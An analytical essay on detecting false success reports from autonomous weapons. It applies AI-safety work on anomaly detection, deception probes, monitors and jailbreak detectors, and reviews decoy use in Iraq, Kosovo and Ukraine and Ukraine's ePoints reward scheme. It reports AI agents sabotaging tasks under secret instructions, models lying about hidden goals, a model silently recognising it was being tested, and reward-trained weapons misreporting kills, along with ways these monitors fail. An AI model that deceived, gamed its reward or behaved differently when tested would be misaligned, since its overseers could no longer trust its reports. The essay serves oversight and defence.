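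One of the Center's toy problems illustrates the difference with two sensors set some distance apart on a diagonal of a grid. In the training data, whenever the second fires exactly 200 steps after the first, the cause is one moving object passing both. Later, two separate objects happen to trigger the sensors with the same timing, so the readings are identical but the cause is new. Similarly, a flash and a lasting hot spot normally occur together because a launcher blew up and burned, but a warhead that exploded beside a fuel drum could produce the same two readings. To detect such a change in cause automatically, the Center needs a precise definition of an explanation and a way to find explanations inside large models. It said there was "a good chance" that finding them would prove impossible.

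Simpler statistical versions already exist. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two language models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained certain names and to use a faulty rule when it contained others. They fitted detectors to the activations on easy questions that the models answered properly, then tested whether the detectors could recognise the faulty rule on hard questions. When the detectors could also use unlabelled test data, one method averaged an AUROC of 0.94 on one model and 0.79 on the other, where its results on several topics were close to guessing. No detector worked across all models and tasks, and the researchers suggest using such methods only where little is at stake.

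The researchers also found that an earlier version of the test had been too easy because it used one name for all the normal cases and another for all the faulty ones, so a detector could succeed by recognising the name. When they used 16 names of each kind and kept the test names separate from the training names, the scores dropped on nearly every topic, often by a lot.

A different approach is to have a second model read what an agent wrote and did. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark of such detectors, found that the best three reached an AUROC of about 0.96 and a weaker one only 0.82. The stronger detectors were almost perfect on reward tampering and did worst where an agent had exploited flaws in its environment. However, the agent's transcript has to contain enough evidence, and models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability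 team priorities update*, gives this as one reason Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wants better ways of monitoring activations directly.

The best results so far for probes come from FAR.AI, a research organisation. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that the speaking model had reason to know was false. Most of the transcripts contain the evidence needed to label them, such as a tool result that the model then misreports. The labels therefore take little work to produce, and they can be used for any model.

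The researchers then tested probes on AI agents that had an ordinary task and secret instructions to do something else. After each action, they inserted the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They supplied the answer "No" in one copy and "Yes" in another, and compared the probe's scores for the two. On one set of tests, the best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7%, against 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. On a second set, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%. These improvements are small, but the probes take far less compute to run.

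In another test, two models gave the same denial of having a certain hidden goal, but one of them was lying. With their reasoning removed, a reader could not have told which. A probe distinguished the two with an AUROC of 99.5%, catching 94% of the lies with 3% false alarms.

Hollinsworth and colleagues deliberately try to detect only knowing falsehoods, which they define as statements the model itself believes to be false. This excludes a drone that films only the burnt side of a launcher and a classifier that has learned from bad labels that smoke means a kill. The sabotaging agents were following instructions, so the result doesn't show that probes would recognise a habit of misreporting that arose in training. Most of the transcripts in the training collection are also artificial.

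*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes another method, which turns activations into readable text. It trains one model to describe a set of activations in words and a second to rebuild the activations from the description. A description that allows a good reconstruction must contain much of the original information, though nothing in the training directly rewards it for being faithful. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model had recognised that it was being tested without saying so. If a weapon's software could do the same on a firing range, its results there would not be reliable evidence of how it would behave in combat.

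In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that it had become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques for monitoring activations. An army has less data than Anthropic and no chatbot transcripts to practise on, so it would probably need to do even more testing before relying on these techniques.

### From the firing range to combat

Applied to weapons, the method would go roughly like this:

1. The army fires drones at real or realistic targets on an instrumented range and inspects each target afterwards. Strikes whose measurements match what the inspectors found form the trusted set.
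2. It collects the records of combat strikes that nobody has checked. These form the untrusted set.
3. On a computer on the ground, it trains a model to predict each measurement, such as the fuze signal, the heat at the impact point and the status message. The model works from the pictures of the target, the planned approach, the terrain, the weather and the software version.
4. It trains a probe to separate the trusted strikes from combat strikes whose measurements contradict one another.
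5. It ranks the combat strikes in which every measurement shows success, and sends the most suspicious ones to analysts.

A strike doesn't belong in the trusted set if the drone reported the launcher destroyed and inspectors on the range find it intact, but it may be the most useful record the army has. Roger and colleagues assumed that no labelled fake positives would be available, because the labels would have to come from an extra measurement that might also be fooled. But an inspector who can walk up to the launcher and try to start it is difficult to fool. The army should keep most of these strikes out of training and use them to test the detector.

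The detector may also work before a strike, because the benchmark's techniques require only a model that can predict the final measurements, not the measurements themselves. The army could therefore score a planned approach while the operator can still stop it, and request another picture of the target if the score is suspicious.

**Different terrain.** In step 4, every trusted strike comes from the range and every contradictory one from combat. If the range is in a desert and the war is among fields and villages, the probe can separate the two groups perfectly by detecting desert. It would then give nearly every combat strike a suspicious score and be useless for ranking them. The names in Johnston and colleagues' first test allowed the same shortcut. *RH-Detect* notes a related problem with scoring: an AUROC calculated over pooled sources can be high because the detector tells the sources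 apart. The army can reduce the problem by adding independently checked combat strikes to the trusted set and contradictory range strikes to the other group. It should also calculate the AUROC separately for each region and season.

**Enemy action.** The benchmark paper acknowledges that its best technique can't handle interference by someone other than the AI. If an enemy jams the drone's signals but the drone still destroys the launcher, the record contains signs of interference even though the report is true. The record may contain similar signs when the enemy successfully fakes a kill and the report is false. A detector trained only on a range without a realistic opponent learns nothing about either case.

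A detector's detection rate is hard to estimate from a few labelled failures. Suppose inspectors have identified 20 false success reports and the detector catches 16. The estimated rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. If 5% of success reports are false, the army has to check about 400 to find 20. Roger and colleagues suggest two ways to obtain more examples for training. People can create partial tampering by hand, for instance by falsifying only one sensor's reading, or engineers can train a copy of the AI to tamper in an environment where it does no harm. These examples include only tampering that people thought of or the copy happened to discover, so they don't replace real failures for testing.

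A probe can find the launcher's condition in a model's activations only if the model computes something like it. The small network in a seeker compares pixels with pictures of launchers, and its last input is a frame from before the impact. Its activations may contain hints that the target looked odd, which could help to expose a decoy, but they can't contain information about what the explosion did. Step 3 therefore uses a separate model on the ground, which also has to be capable enough. In the benchmark, the techniques failed on function correctness, where a model's AUROC for predicting the measurements was about 0.8, compared with above 0.9 on the vault data. Every technique performed worse on the vault data with smaller models that had little coding ability.

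A language-model agent that plans the mission and writes the strike report is a better candidate for a probe. It processes the telemetry and pictures before it writes "destroyed", so its activations may well contain evidence that the report is false. The army would need to obtain those activations, but the vendor may regard them as secret, and they are lost when a one-way drone destroys itself. Transmitting 4,096 16-bit numbers from each of six layers would take about 0.4 megabits for every word or part of a word, a large share of a small drone's radio link. The drone could compute the probe's score on board and send only that, but then the army would have to trust the computer it is checking. It is probably better to run an identical copy of the agent on the ground with the inputs that the drone transmitted. This only reveals what the agent did with those inputs, so it won't help if the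 drone left out the important frames.

### Fifty false reports in a thousand

When false reports are rare, most of a good detector's flags are wrong, as with the alarms from comparing sensors. If 50 of 1,000 success reports are false, a detector that catches 80% of false reports and wrongly flags 10% of true ones will flag 40 false reports and 95 true ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
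| Launcher destroyed | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Launcher survived | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The detector flags 135 reports, of which 40 (30%) are false. Of the 865 it doesn't flag, 10 (1.2%) are false, compared with 5% of all 1,000 reports. If the detector's scores for true and false reports follow bell curves of equal width, these rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.93, the same as the best vault probe's.

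A flag is therefore a good reason to take a picture of the launcher, but a poor reason to put it back on the target list as a survivor, because seven in ten flagged launchers have been destroyed. It is an even worse reason to accuse a vendor. The satellite analyst described earlier, who recognises 90% of failures, would find 36 surviving launchers in images of the 135 flagged strikes, compared with about six in images of 135 randomly chosen strikes. An image of a flagged strike is worth buying if wrongly writing off a working launcher does at least about four times as much harm as the image costs. For an unflagged strike, the harm has to be about 96 times the cost.

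The army should still check some unflagged strikes at random. Finding one false report among them would take about 87 perfect checks on average. This is tedious, but only random checks can reveal a kind of failure that the detector always misses. They also show whether the share of success reports that are false is still 5%. For version C, the drone that won its trial by disguising failures, that share is 44%. If the same detector were applied to 1,000 of C's reports, 86% of its flags would be correct, but 15% of the unflagged reports would be false, far more than the 1.2% a commander would expect from the detector's manual.

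The number of flags can be used to estimate how many reports are false only if the detector's rates hold. If they do, 135 flags in 1,000 reports would mean that 50 are false, and 205 flags after a software update would mean that 150 are. But if snow on the ground had raised the false-alarm rate from 10% to 13.5%, the detector would flag 135 reports even if none were false. A sudden rise in flags should prompt checks, which can settle whether false reports or false alarms have increased.

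The detector's error rates may also be unreliable, because they depend on the threshold for raising a flag. To choose a threshold without labels, Roger and colleagues fitted two bell curves to the scores of all the apparent successes in the vault data and treated the more suspicious group as the fakes. They aimed to let through 5% of the fakes, and their two best probes let through 3.8% and 3.5%. If the scores had followed bell curves of equal width, catching that many fakes with the better probe would have meant also flagging about 38% of the real successes. In combat, duds, decoys and tampering might each form a separate group of scores, in which case two curves would fit them badly.

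A high AUROC doesn't guarantee useful detection at the chosen threshold. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) examines detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model break its rules. For one model and one family of jailbreaks, detection rose from 11% to 100% as the false-alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. For another model, detection of that family ranged from 0% to 100% depending only on which reference examples the researchers drew, while the overall AUROC hardly changed. A vendor offering an army a strike-report detector with an AUROC of 0.96 should therefore also have to state how many false reports of each kind it caught, at what threshold, and how much those numbers changed with a different set of range strikes.

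## Telling enemy deception from tampering by the weapon

A detector may flag a false report without revealing whether the enemy or the weapon made it false. Suppose the example drone reports a launcher destroyed, and the next day a satellite photographs the launcher driving away. The enemy may have lit a fire beside it to make it look hit, or the drone's software may have sent only the smokiest frames. In both cases the assessor has a video of smoke at the right coordinates and the word "destroyed".

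Enemy deception and tampering need different remedies. If the enemy fooled the weapon, the army needs better recognition but can keep using the weapon in the meantime if someone else checks the results. If the software is tampering, the army should withdraw it, because better recognition would not remove the reason to misreport and might make the false reports more convincing.

If an army mistakes tampering by the weapon for enemy deception, it will collect pictures of decoys, retrain the recogniser and go on believing the weapon's reports. If it mistakes deception for tampering, it will withdraw a sound weapon and may replace it with one that the same decoys can fool. An enemy that learned that false reports lead to withdrawals could use decoys to get rid of a weapon that worked.

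### How the false reports should differ

An enemy may try to make a live target look dead, or a dead one look alive so that the attacker wastes another weapon on it. Deception can therefore cause false reports of failure as well as of success. If software is scored on kills, hiding a real kill doesn't raise its score, unless the scoring rule would count the same target twice. If checks find 40 false successes and 15 wrecks that the weapon had reported as working launchers, tampering could explain the false successes, but the false failures must have another cause.

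Deception also takes people, materials and planning, so it should follow particular enemy units. The doctrine manual on deception that NATO (2023) published has separate sections on planning a deception, carrying it out, ending it and assessing it. False reports caused by a deception should likewise begin in certain places on certain dates, and stop or change when the enemy unit moves away or notices that the trick has failed. (The manual has at least 14 pages on deceiving an enemy, but its section on counter-deception takes up no more than one.)

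Tampering should vary with the weapon's software version and what that version was rewarded for. If an update caused the tampering, false reports should rise on every front where the army installed the update, including places where the enemy has no decoys.

Ordinary errors should depend on the conditions in which the weapon is used. GAO found that in 1991, sensors sold as all-weather did worse than the Pentagon had reported, or didn't work at all, at higher altitudes or in cloud, smoke, dust and high humidity. Such errors should appear in any weapon with the same sensor, and engineers should be able to reproduce them at a test range on a hazy day.

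| | Enemy deception | Tampering | Ordinary error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direction of the false reports | Success or failure | Success | Either, depending on the fault |
| What they follow | Places, enemy units and dates | Software version and reward | Light, weather, altitude and terrain |
| Other weapons in the same place | Make the same mistake if their sensors are similar | Report normally | Make the same mistake if they share the sensor |
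| A range with no enemy | The false reports stop | They may continue, unless the software behaves differently when tested | They continue in the same conditions |

In practice, different causes can produce the same pattern. A software update can introduce an ordinary bug, and the resulting errors will appear wherever that version runs, just as tampering would. An enemy can save its decoys for hazy days. A single pattern is therefore a reason to run a particular test, but it is rarely enough to establish the cause.

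### Decoys in Iraq, Kosovo and Ukraine

An assessor's readiness to suspect the enemy should depend partly on how common deception is, and the record suggests that it is very common. When A-10 pilots flew low over Iraq's Tawakalna Division in February 1991, they saw that only about half the revetments (pits with earth walls that protect vehicles) held real targets. Andrews reports that the rest held old farm equipment, plywood decoys, pickup trucks and barrels of oil. Pilots at higher altitudes couldn't tell the difference, so if they chose revetments at random, about half their bombs would have been dropped on false targets.

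The Iraqis also made working vehicles look destroyed. They lit fires beside some when fighter aircraft were in the area, and moved others into revetments that earlier strikes had scorched. This was a good tactic against pilots such as the F-16 pilot who wrote in his journal on 31 January that he would pick "whatever target looks least scorched".

How much attackers knew about the decoys depended on how they attacked. Units that bombed without seeing their targets had little idea that decoys were a problem. An army officer who had worked with the air command recalled after the war that the Iraqis had made few attempts at camouflage or deception. A weapon's operators may never mention decoys simply because the weapon can't detect them.

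The hunt for Iraq's mobile Scud launchers went worse. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 of them, and special forces claimed another 20 or so. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, a postwar study quoted on Frontline's *weapons* page, concluded that most and perhaps all of the objects they hit were decoys, tanker trucks or other things that resembled launchers. As far as the survey shows, the tanker trucks were not put there to fool pilots, so the total mixes deception with ordinary error. Both aircrews and special forces reported these kills, which suggests that the problem lay with the targets rather than any one weapon. But the US Department of Defense notes that American forces were under enormous pressure to do something about the Scuds, and that pressure may have made both groups slow to doubt a kill.

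The Kosovo campaign of 1999 has better accounting and a less certain answer. NATO said at the end of the campaign that it had hit 110 tanks. In July it sent a team to visit 429 sites, and in September it reduced the figure to 93. Castle (1999), in *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence*, gives the breakdown of the 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns that NATO examined:

- 26 had left a wreck that the team found
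- 67 had support from other sources
- 19 were duplicate reports
- 60 were impossible to confirm
- 9 had hit decoys

This count attributes 5% of the reports to decoys, but it includes only the decoys that NATO recognised. An aircrew's claim counted as supported if one further source backed it, and that source could be the aircraft's own cockpit video, even if the video showed a bomb hitting a good decoy. Some of the 67 supported strikes and the 60 unconfirmed ones may therefore have hit decoys too. If all of them did, decoys would explain 136 of the 181 reports, or 75%, and the breakdown alone can't rule that out.

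Some evidence suggests that the true figure was above nine. The Independent described an unpublished report for NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, on tricks that had worked against the surveillance aircraft. The Serbs had protected a bridge by building another out of polyethylene sheeting 300 metres away, and pilots "destroyed" the fake many times. Dummy tanks made of black logs on old lorry wheels took many more hits than real tanks. If that is right, most hits on dummies must be among the supported or unconfirmed strikes, or missing from the 181.

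The wrecks left behind don't settle how many vehicles NATO hit, because the Serbs may have removed others. A British minister told Parliament that the 26 wrecks were 14 tanks and 12 self-propelled guns, and that evidence on the ground confirmed the destruction of only 12 of the 153 armoured carriers NATO counted as struck (Hansard, 2000). NATO said the Serbs had removed what they could. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000), by a consultant who had worked on the analysis for the US Air Force, supports this explanation. The Serbs had until 20 June to leave and about 100 heavy transporters, and they had no reason to take the 26 wrecks home because all were beyond repair.

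This is plausible, but the site would also be empty if the strike had missed and the tank had left, or if the target had been a dummy that the Serbs carried away. A Serbian general put his losses at 13 tanks, close to the 14 that NATO found, but he also claimed to have shot down 47 NATO aircraft, which makes his count less credible. If autonomous weapons had filed the 181 reports, investigators couldn't have determined from this evidence how many false ones were due to Serbian deception and how many to the software.

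Making decoys has become an industry in Ukraine. Euromaidan Press (2026) describes units that build their own from junk, small workshops that sell fake vehicles, and foreign firms that supply the most convincing inflatable ones. The decoys needn't be very good, because both sides watch for targets with low-resolution video that hides the flaws in a fake. An analysis for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, explains that jamming and air defences force them to use cheap reconnaissance drones, which produce this video.

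The attackers sometimes publicise their mistakes as victories. Forces News, a British military outlet, describes a Russian video of a drone homing in on an M270 rocket launcher that was really an inflatable. The evidence seems to come largely from the inflatable's designer, who has a product to sell. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state outlet with an interest of its own, says a decoy is useful even when the drone operator correctly suspects one, because the operator must then doubt real targets too.

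An outside inventory can sometimes expose false claims without anyone visiting the site. In August 2022, *Washington Post* (2022), published by The Kyiv Independent, relayed a Ukrainian official's claim that wooden copies of American HIMARS rocket launchers had drawn at least 10 Russian cruise missiles. At about that time, according to Army Recognition, the Pentagon said that all 16 HIMARS it had supplied were still working. If the Pentagon was right, any earlier report that one of those launchers had been destroyed was false, even if convincing video supported it.

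Russia sends its own decoys with its attack drones. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) counts 5,131 launches that month, of which 3,065 were strike drones and 2,066 (40%) were decoys. Breaking Defense (2026), citing a British think tank's analysis, reported that Russia was still mixing decoys into waves of many hundreds of drones in July 2026. An autonomous interceptor that shot down drones from the December mix at random could truthfully report 100 destroyed when only about 60 were strike drones. These sources show that decoys are common but not how often they succeed, because none gives the share of all strike reports in Ukraine that are false.

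### Tests to run, starting with the cheapest

The quickest test needs no new flight. The army replays the weapon's raw sensor data through a separate recognition model, from a different developer, which doesn't receive the weapon's label or its claim of success. The result narrows down where the false value entered:

- If the separate model also sees a destroyed launcher, the data themselves are misleading. The enemy may have staged the scene, or the weapon may have chosen a flattering angle or altered the data before recording them.
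- If it sees plywood where the weapon reported a launcher, the fault lies in the weapon's interpretation, through weak recognition or biased labels.
- If the raw frames contain signs of a miss that the transmitted ones lack, the weapon's selection of frames is at fault, and an engineer has to find out whether a fixed rule or a learned habit chose them.

The last comparison isn't possible with a one-way drone.

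In January 2026, some Russians celebrated when a drone from the elite Rubicon unit seemed to have hit a Ukrainian F-16 at an air base about 200 kilometres from the front. Trench Art's *There Are A Bunch Of Fake F-16s Sitting Around In Ukraine* (2026) concluded from the aircraft's appearance in the drone's own video that it was a fake. The drone's camera had therefore captured the information needed to reject the target before the strike, and the recording preserved it.

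Agreement between the two models is weaker evidence than disagreement. Computer-vision researchers have shown since 2013 that specially designed patterns can make a recognition network mislabel an object that a person would identify easily. Printed versions can also work on real objects, though less reliably as the distance, angle and light change. A pattern made to fool one network often fools others trained on similar pictures, so it might fool the separate model too. A person should therefore also look at the frames, because people and networks tend to make different mistakes, and a pattern that fools both networks may look very odd to a person.

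The next test is to send a different type of weapon to the same sector, preferably one that has a different sensor and developer and gets no credit for the first weapon's results. If the second weapon also reports kills that turn out to be false, the cause is more likely to be something in the sector than the first weapon. If its reports are accurate, tampering by the first weapon becomes more likely, but enemy deception is still possible, because a radar might reject a plywood launcher that every camera accepts. The A-10 pilots of 1991 could see the junk in the revetments only because they flew lower than the other crews. Investigators should therefore check whether the difference comes from what each weapon could observe before they call it tampering.

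The army can also compare the weapon's reports when kills earn credit with its reports when they don't. Haze should fool the weapon equally often in both cases, and so should decoys, since the enemy doesn't know when kills earn credit. If false reports fall from 15 in 50 to 5 in 50 when kills stop earning credit, the incentive probably caused the difference. For a human unit, the army could announce before randomly chosen sorties that the results won't count. Software that no longer learns won't react to an announcement, so engineers would have to train two versions on the same data, one rewarded for reported kills and the other for verified ones. For a language-model agent, they could say in its instructions that inspectors will visit the site.

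The results of that last variation need careful interpretation, because an honest but overconfident agent might also become more cautious. If it reports fewer true kills as well as fewer false ones, it has only raised its standard of proof. No change in its reports is also weak evidence, since a habit learned in training can continue after the reward is removed.

Inspectors look for the deceiver's physical traces last because the search is slow and they have to reach the site. Burnt plywood, torn fabric, a heater or lorry wheels under charred logs would show that the weapon hit a decoy. An undamaged launcher next to a burnt oil drum suggests staging. If the launcher is undamaged and inspectors find neither a decoy nor signs of a staged fire, the false report more probably began in the weapon or on the ground station. The enemy can remove the evidence, as happened in Kosovo. Even if inspectors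 find a decoy at the impact point, it doesn't explain why the weapon failed to reject it.

### Two versions in two sectors

Suppose software versions A and B have each reported 50 kills in sector 1 and 50 in sector 2, and inspectors have checked all 200. The table gives the number of false reports they might find in each group of 50.

| | A, sector 1 | A, sector 2 | B, sector 1 | B, sector 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
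| The fault follows the weapon | 15 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| The fault follows the place | 15 | 5 | 15 | 5 |

Both rows contain 40 false reports out of 200, so the overall rate of 20% can't distinguish them. A commander who saw only the results from A in sector 1 couldn't identify the cause either, because that figure is 15 in both rows.

In the upper row, 30 of A's 100 reports are false, compared with 10 of B's. If the two versions were equally reliable, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. With only 10 reports in each group, the same rates would give A 6 false reports and B 2, and a gap that large would arise by chance nearly one time in four. The army therefore needs to check many strikes before it can attribute a fault this way.

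Neither pattern fully identifies the cause. A fault that follows version A could be tampering or a bug. The army should stop using A either way, but only tampering would give it reason to distrust everything else trained on the same reward. A fault that follows sector 1 could come from decoys or from dust. If the false reports stop when a particular enemy unit leaves and the weather hasn't changed, decoys are the better explanation.

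Real deployments are seldom this balanced. Suppose the rate of false reports depends only on the sector, at 30% in sector 1 and 10% in sector 2, but the army sends A mostly to sector 1 because the fighting there is harder. If 80 of A's 100 reports come from sector 1 and only 20 of B's do, A will have 26 false reports (24 + 2) and B will have 14 (6 + 8). A looks nearly twice as bad, though the two versions are equally reliable. Comparing them within each sector shows that their rates are the same. But A will still look worse if it also gets the harder targets inside sector 1, for example because it flies at night, and nobody recorded that.

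Random assignment helps balance differences nobody recorded. Just before each launch, a random draw chooses between A and B, and the crew doesn't learn which. Over many launches, both versions will then face about the same mix of night flights, clever decoys and bad weather. The army should compare false kill reports per launch rather than per reported kill, because the draw balances only the launches. If A reports a kill in confusing cases where B reports "unknown", A's reported kills will include harder cases than B's.

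A drawback of random assignment is that the army has to keep using a version it suspects. It should do so only for strikes that somebody will check anyway, and never where people will rely on the result before the check is complete. Random assignment also can't separate the effects of two changes that arrived together. If version A came with a new camera, the comparison couldn't show which of the two caused a difference.

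### When the weapon gains from being fooled

Deception and tampering can also reinforce each other. Rewarding a weapon for apparent kills does not teach it to reject decoys, and striking a decoy may even earn it the most reward.

Suppose a strike on a real launcher destroys it 60% of the time and looks successful 70% of the time, while a strike on a plywood decoy looks successful 95% of the time because plywood burns easily and the decoy can't move. If the reward is one point for each apparent kill, the expected score is 0.70 for striking the real launcher and 0.95 for striking the decoy. If the drone passes up the decoy and has an even chance of finding a real launcher before its battery runs out, its expected score drops to 0.35. Training on this reward therefore discourages the drone from using camera evidence that a target is plywood.

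The enemy has every reason to build more decoys once it sees that they work. The table shows what happens over 1,000 strikes.

| Share of strikes that hit decoys | Kills reported | Launchers destroyed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 700 | 600 |
| 50% | 825 | 300 |
| 80% | 900 | 120 |

As the enemy's deception improves, the weapon's score rises by 29% while its real effect falls by 80%. A commander who relies on reported kills will want more of these drones. The enemy will also want the commander to buy them, and neither side needs to know the other's reasons.

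No public evidence shows this happening with an autonomous weapon. The 1991 Gulf War suggests how it could start, because people there also had to judge success by visible signs. The A-10 wing commanders proposed heavy, concentrated attacks on chosen areas, with the rule "If it doesn't explode move on". The rule made sense for pilots who couldn't see into the revetments, but some revetments held barrels of oil, which might well have burned like a real target. The enemy has most reason to imitate whatever sign the attacker accepts as proof of a kill, and a weapon rewarded for that sign learns to look for it.

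The mixed case would produce a different pattern in the two-by-two comparison. A might have 25 false reports in sector 1, where the decoys are, and 5 in sector 2, while B has 5 in each, again for a total of 40. An assessor who looked only at A would blame sector 1, and a tester who flew A on a range without decoys would find nothing wrong with it. But B has only 5 false reports in sector 1, so the sector alone can't explain the fault.

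A bug that only decoys trigger would look the same, so the assessor has to find out whether A was unable to recognise the decoys or had no incentive to reject them. If B uses the same camera and rejects most of them, the camera doesn't explain A's failure. Replaying A's recordings can show whether the frames from before the strike contained enough information to identify the plywood. If they did, and A's training rewarded apparent kills, the reward is the first thing to suspect. Adding thousands of decoy pictures to A's training data would then help little, because training would still reward the software for each decoy it hit.

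## Rewarding only results that have been checked

A weapon rewarded for apparent kills learns to produce the appearance of kills, so it makes sense to reward only results that somebody else has checked. Ukraine already does this for human crews on a very large scale. Its ePoints programme, officially "Army of Drones Bonus", gives military units points for strikes they can prove on video, and the units spend the points on equipment. Nobody is publicly known to have trained an autonomous weapon on these points, but the programme shows how people behave when a reward depends on strike video.

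### How a unit earns points

The programme began as a pilot in August 2024. According to Shevko (2025), in *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified*, a claim needs two clips, one from the attacking drone as it approaches the target and one from a reconnaissance drone zoomed in on the target to film the result. The unit uploads both to DELTA, the Ukrainian armed forces' shared digital map and command system. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* describes one such pair from April 2026. The attack drone's video cuts out as a Russian soldier starts to run, and the second video shows his body lying motionless in the field.

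Analysts in Kyiv watch the clips and decide whether the target was "hit" or "destroyed", according to the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*. In 2025 a destroyed tank earned 40 points, a damaged one 20 and a destroyed multiple rocket launcher up to 50. The government now keeps the values secret.

Accounts differ on who employs the analysts. *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026) names Brave1, the government agency that devised the programme, while *Record number of russian drones destroyed and increased maritime strikes* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) names a fund under the Ministry of Digital Transformation. Either way, the analysts don't belong to the unit whose claim they judge. But they work for a government that publishes the totals as proof of success, so they are less independent than an outside casualty recorder.

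Confirmed hits nearly doubled from 105,798 in January 2026 to 200,218 in June, according to *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, 2026). Averre gives 257,264 for October, or about 8,300 a day, and notes that a hit doesn't necessarily destroy anything. If an analyst spent two minutes on each video, about 35 people working eight hours a day could watch them all, which is feasible, but nobody could inspect 8,300 sites a day.

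A lot of equipment depends on these decisions. By November, units had ordered over $2 billion of it from the programme's online store, according to Mukhina's *What do front-line units pick most from Ukraine’s unique 1,800-item weapons store?* (2026). Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026) valued the National Guard's 1.7 million points at $195 million, or about $115 a point. If that rate applied to the 2025 point values, a unit that passed off a damaged tank as destroyed would gain an extra $2,300 of equipment. A battalion commander explained in ArmyInform's *There are rewards in E-Points and monetary ones* (2026) that drone operators may also receive money for destroyed equipment.

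The verified footage is also used to train AI models, according to Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov in Censor.NET's *More than 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment delivered* (2026). Averre describes an archive of about five million annotated images, mostly from DELTA, which Britain and Denmark have also arranged to use. The images train software to recognise targets, but they would be less suitable for training software to detect false success reports, because crews submit only their successes. A module added to DELTA early in 2026 records how drone missions went and may supply some of the missing records of failures.

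### Complaints from the crews

The BBC contacted more than a dozen units about the scheme. Some soldiers found it useful and motivating. One, who called himself Dymytro, complained that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits. He also alleged that they deliberately attacked vehicles that were already disabled, to earn more points. This is one soldier's account, and nobody has published a count of such cases.

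Others describe similar problems. Shevko reports that it can be unclear who deserves the credit when artillery, mortars and drones all hit one target, and that some units keep intelligence from their neighbours. dev.ua's *It reminds me of football in the yard* collected complaints from the social network Threads. In one, a user whose profile identified him as a soldier wrote that so many drones rushed to each newly found target that friendly ones had sometimes collided and exploded.

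Colonel Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands a drone regiment, blames a minority of "selfish commanders" rather than the points. He recalls two commanders who together had destroyed three vehicles, one of which was disputed, and who each insisted that the other take the credit. He may be right about most commanders, but a minority could still distort the totals.

The points also influence what crews attack, as the counting rules did in 1991. Shevko describes drone teams that chased armoured vehicles while Russian infantry came dangerously close. Officials treat this influence as a benefit and adjust the point values to steer what crews attack. On 4 December 2026 the Defence Ministry announced that short-range air defence units would earn five times the usual points for shooting down jet-powered attack drones, according to *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*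 (Laichter, 2026).

The effect of changing a reward is harder to measure. A government adviser quoted in *Ukraine Using Macabre Game to Gather Battlefield Data* (Magnuson, 2025) said that raising the reward for an enemy casualty from two points to six had doubled Russian personnel losses in one month. That may well be true, since crews had more reason to hunt infantry. But they also had three times as much reason to film and submit every casualty. If the figure came from the programme's own count, we can't tell how much of the increase came from more casualties and how much from more complete reporting.

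None of these complaints involves a fake video. A strike on a disabled tank produces two genuine clips with the correct time and place, and no seal or signature would reveal anything wrong with them. The checks have to fit the abuse:

| What the unit does | Are the clips genuine? | What could expose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strikes a tank that is already disabled | Yes | A picture from before the strike, or an earlier claim at the same place |
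| Claims another unit's hit | Yes | A comparison of claims by time and place |
| Calls a damaged tank destroyed | Yes | A longer or later look at the tank |
| Edits a clip or submits an old one | No | Hashes, trusted times and the original recording |

There is no confirmed public case of a Ukrainian unit faking a video for points. One widely shared accusation came from Russian channels, which circulated a video presented as a journalistic investigation, alleging that soldiers had uploaded old or AI-generated footage of strikes. Ukrinform's *Russian propaganda spreads AI-generated fake investigation alleging “corruption”* reported that the video named no authors and that the website where the footage was supposedly sold could not be found. Detection software gave a 99.3% probability that AI had generated the narrator's voice. Ukrinform is Ukraine's state news agency, so it has an interest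 in the accusation being false. Exposing one false accusation doesn't prove that every claim in DELTA is genuine.

A Russian case suggests that catching a unit once may not be enough to prevent further false claims about its success. ISW relays a Ukrainian observer's report that a Russian army command investigated the 36th Motorized Rifle Brigade in early 2026 and found that it had exaggerated how much ground it controlled. From June, a Russian blogger credited the same brigade with seizing seven settlements more than 10 kilometres beyond the Russian front line, and several of the supporting videos were suspected AI fakes. ISW thinks these claims probably helped the brigade conceal its failures. How well a check deters false claims depends on how likely it is to catch them and what happens to those caught.

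### How often checks must succeed

Suppose a crew has damaged a tank. An honest claim earns r points. A false claim that the tank is destroyed earns R if nobody detects it and costs a penalty P if somebody does. If checks catch a share a of false claims, a false claim earns on average

(1 − a)R − aP = R − a(R + P)

Honesty pays when r is larger than this, which means

a > (R − r) / (R + P)

With the 2025 values, R is 40 and r is 20. If the penalty is also 40 points, checks have to catch more than 20/80 of false claims, or one in four. With no penalty they have to catch more than one in two. (The penalty is invented for the example. Public accounts of ePoints describe no fixed penalty for a false claim.)

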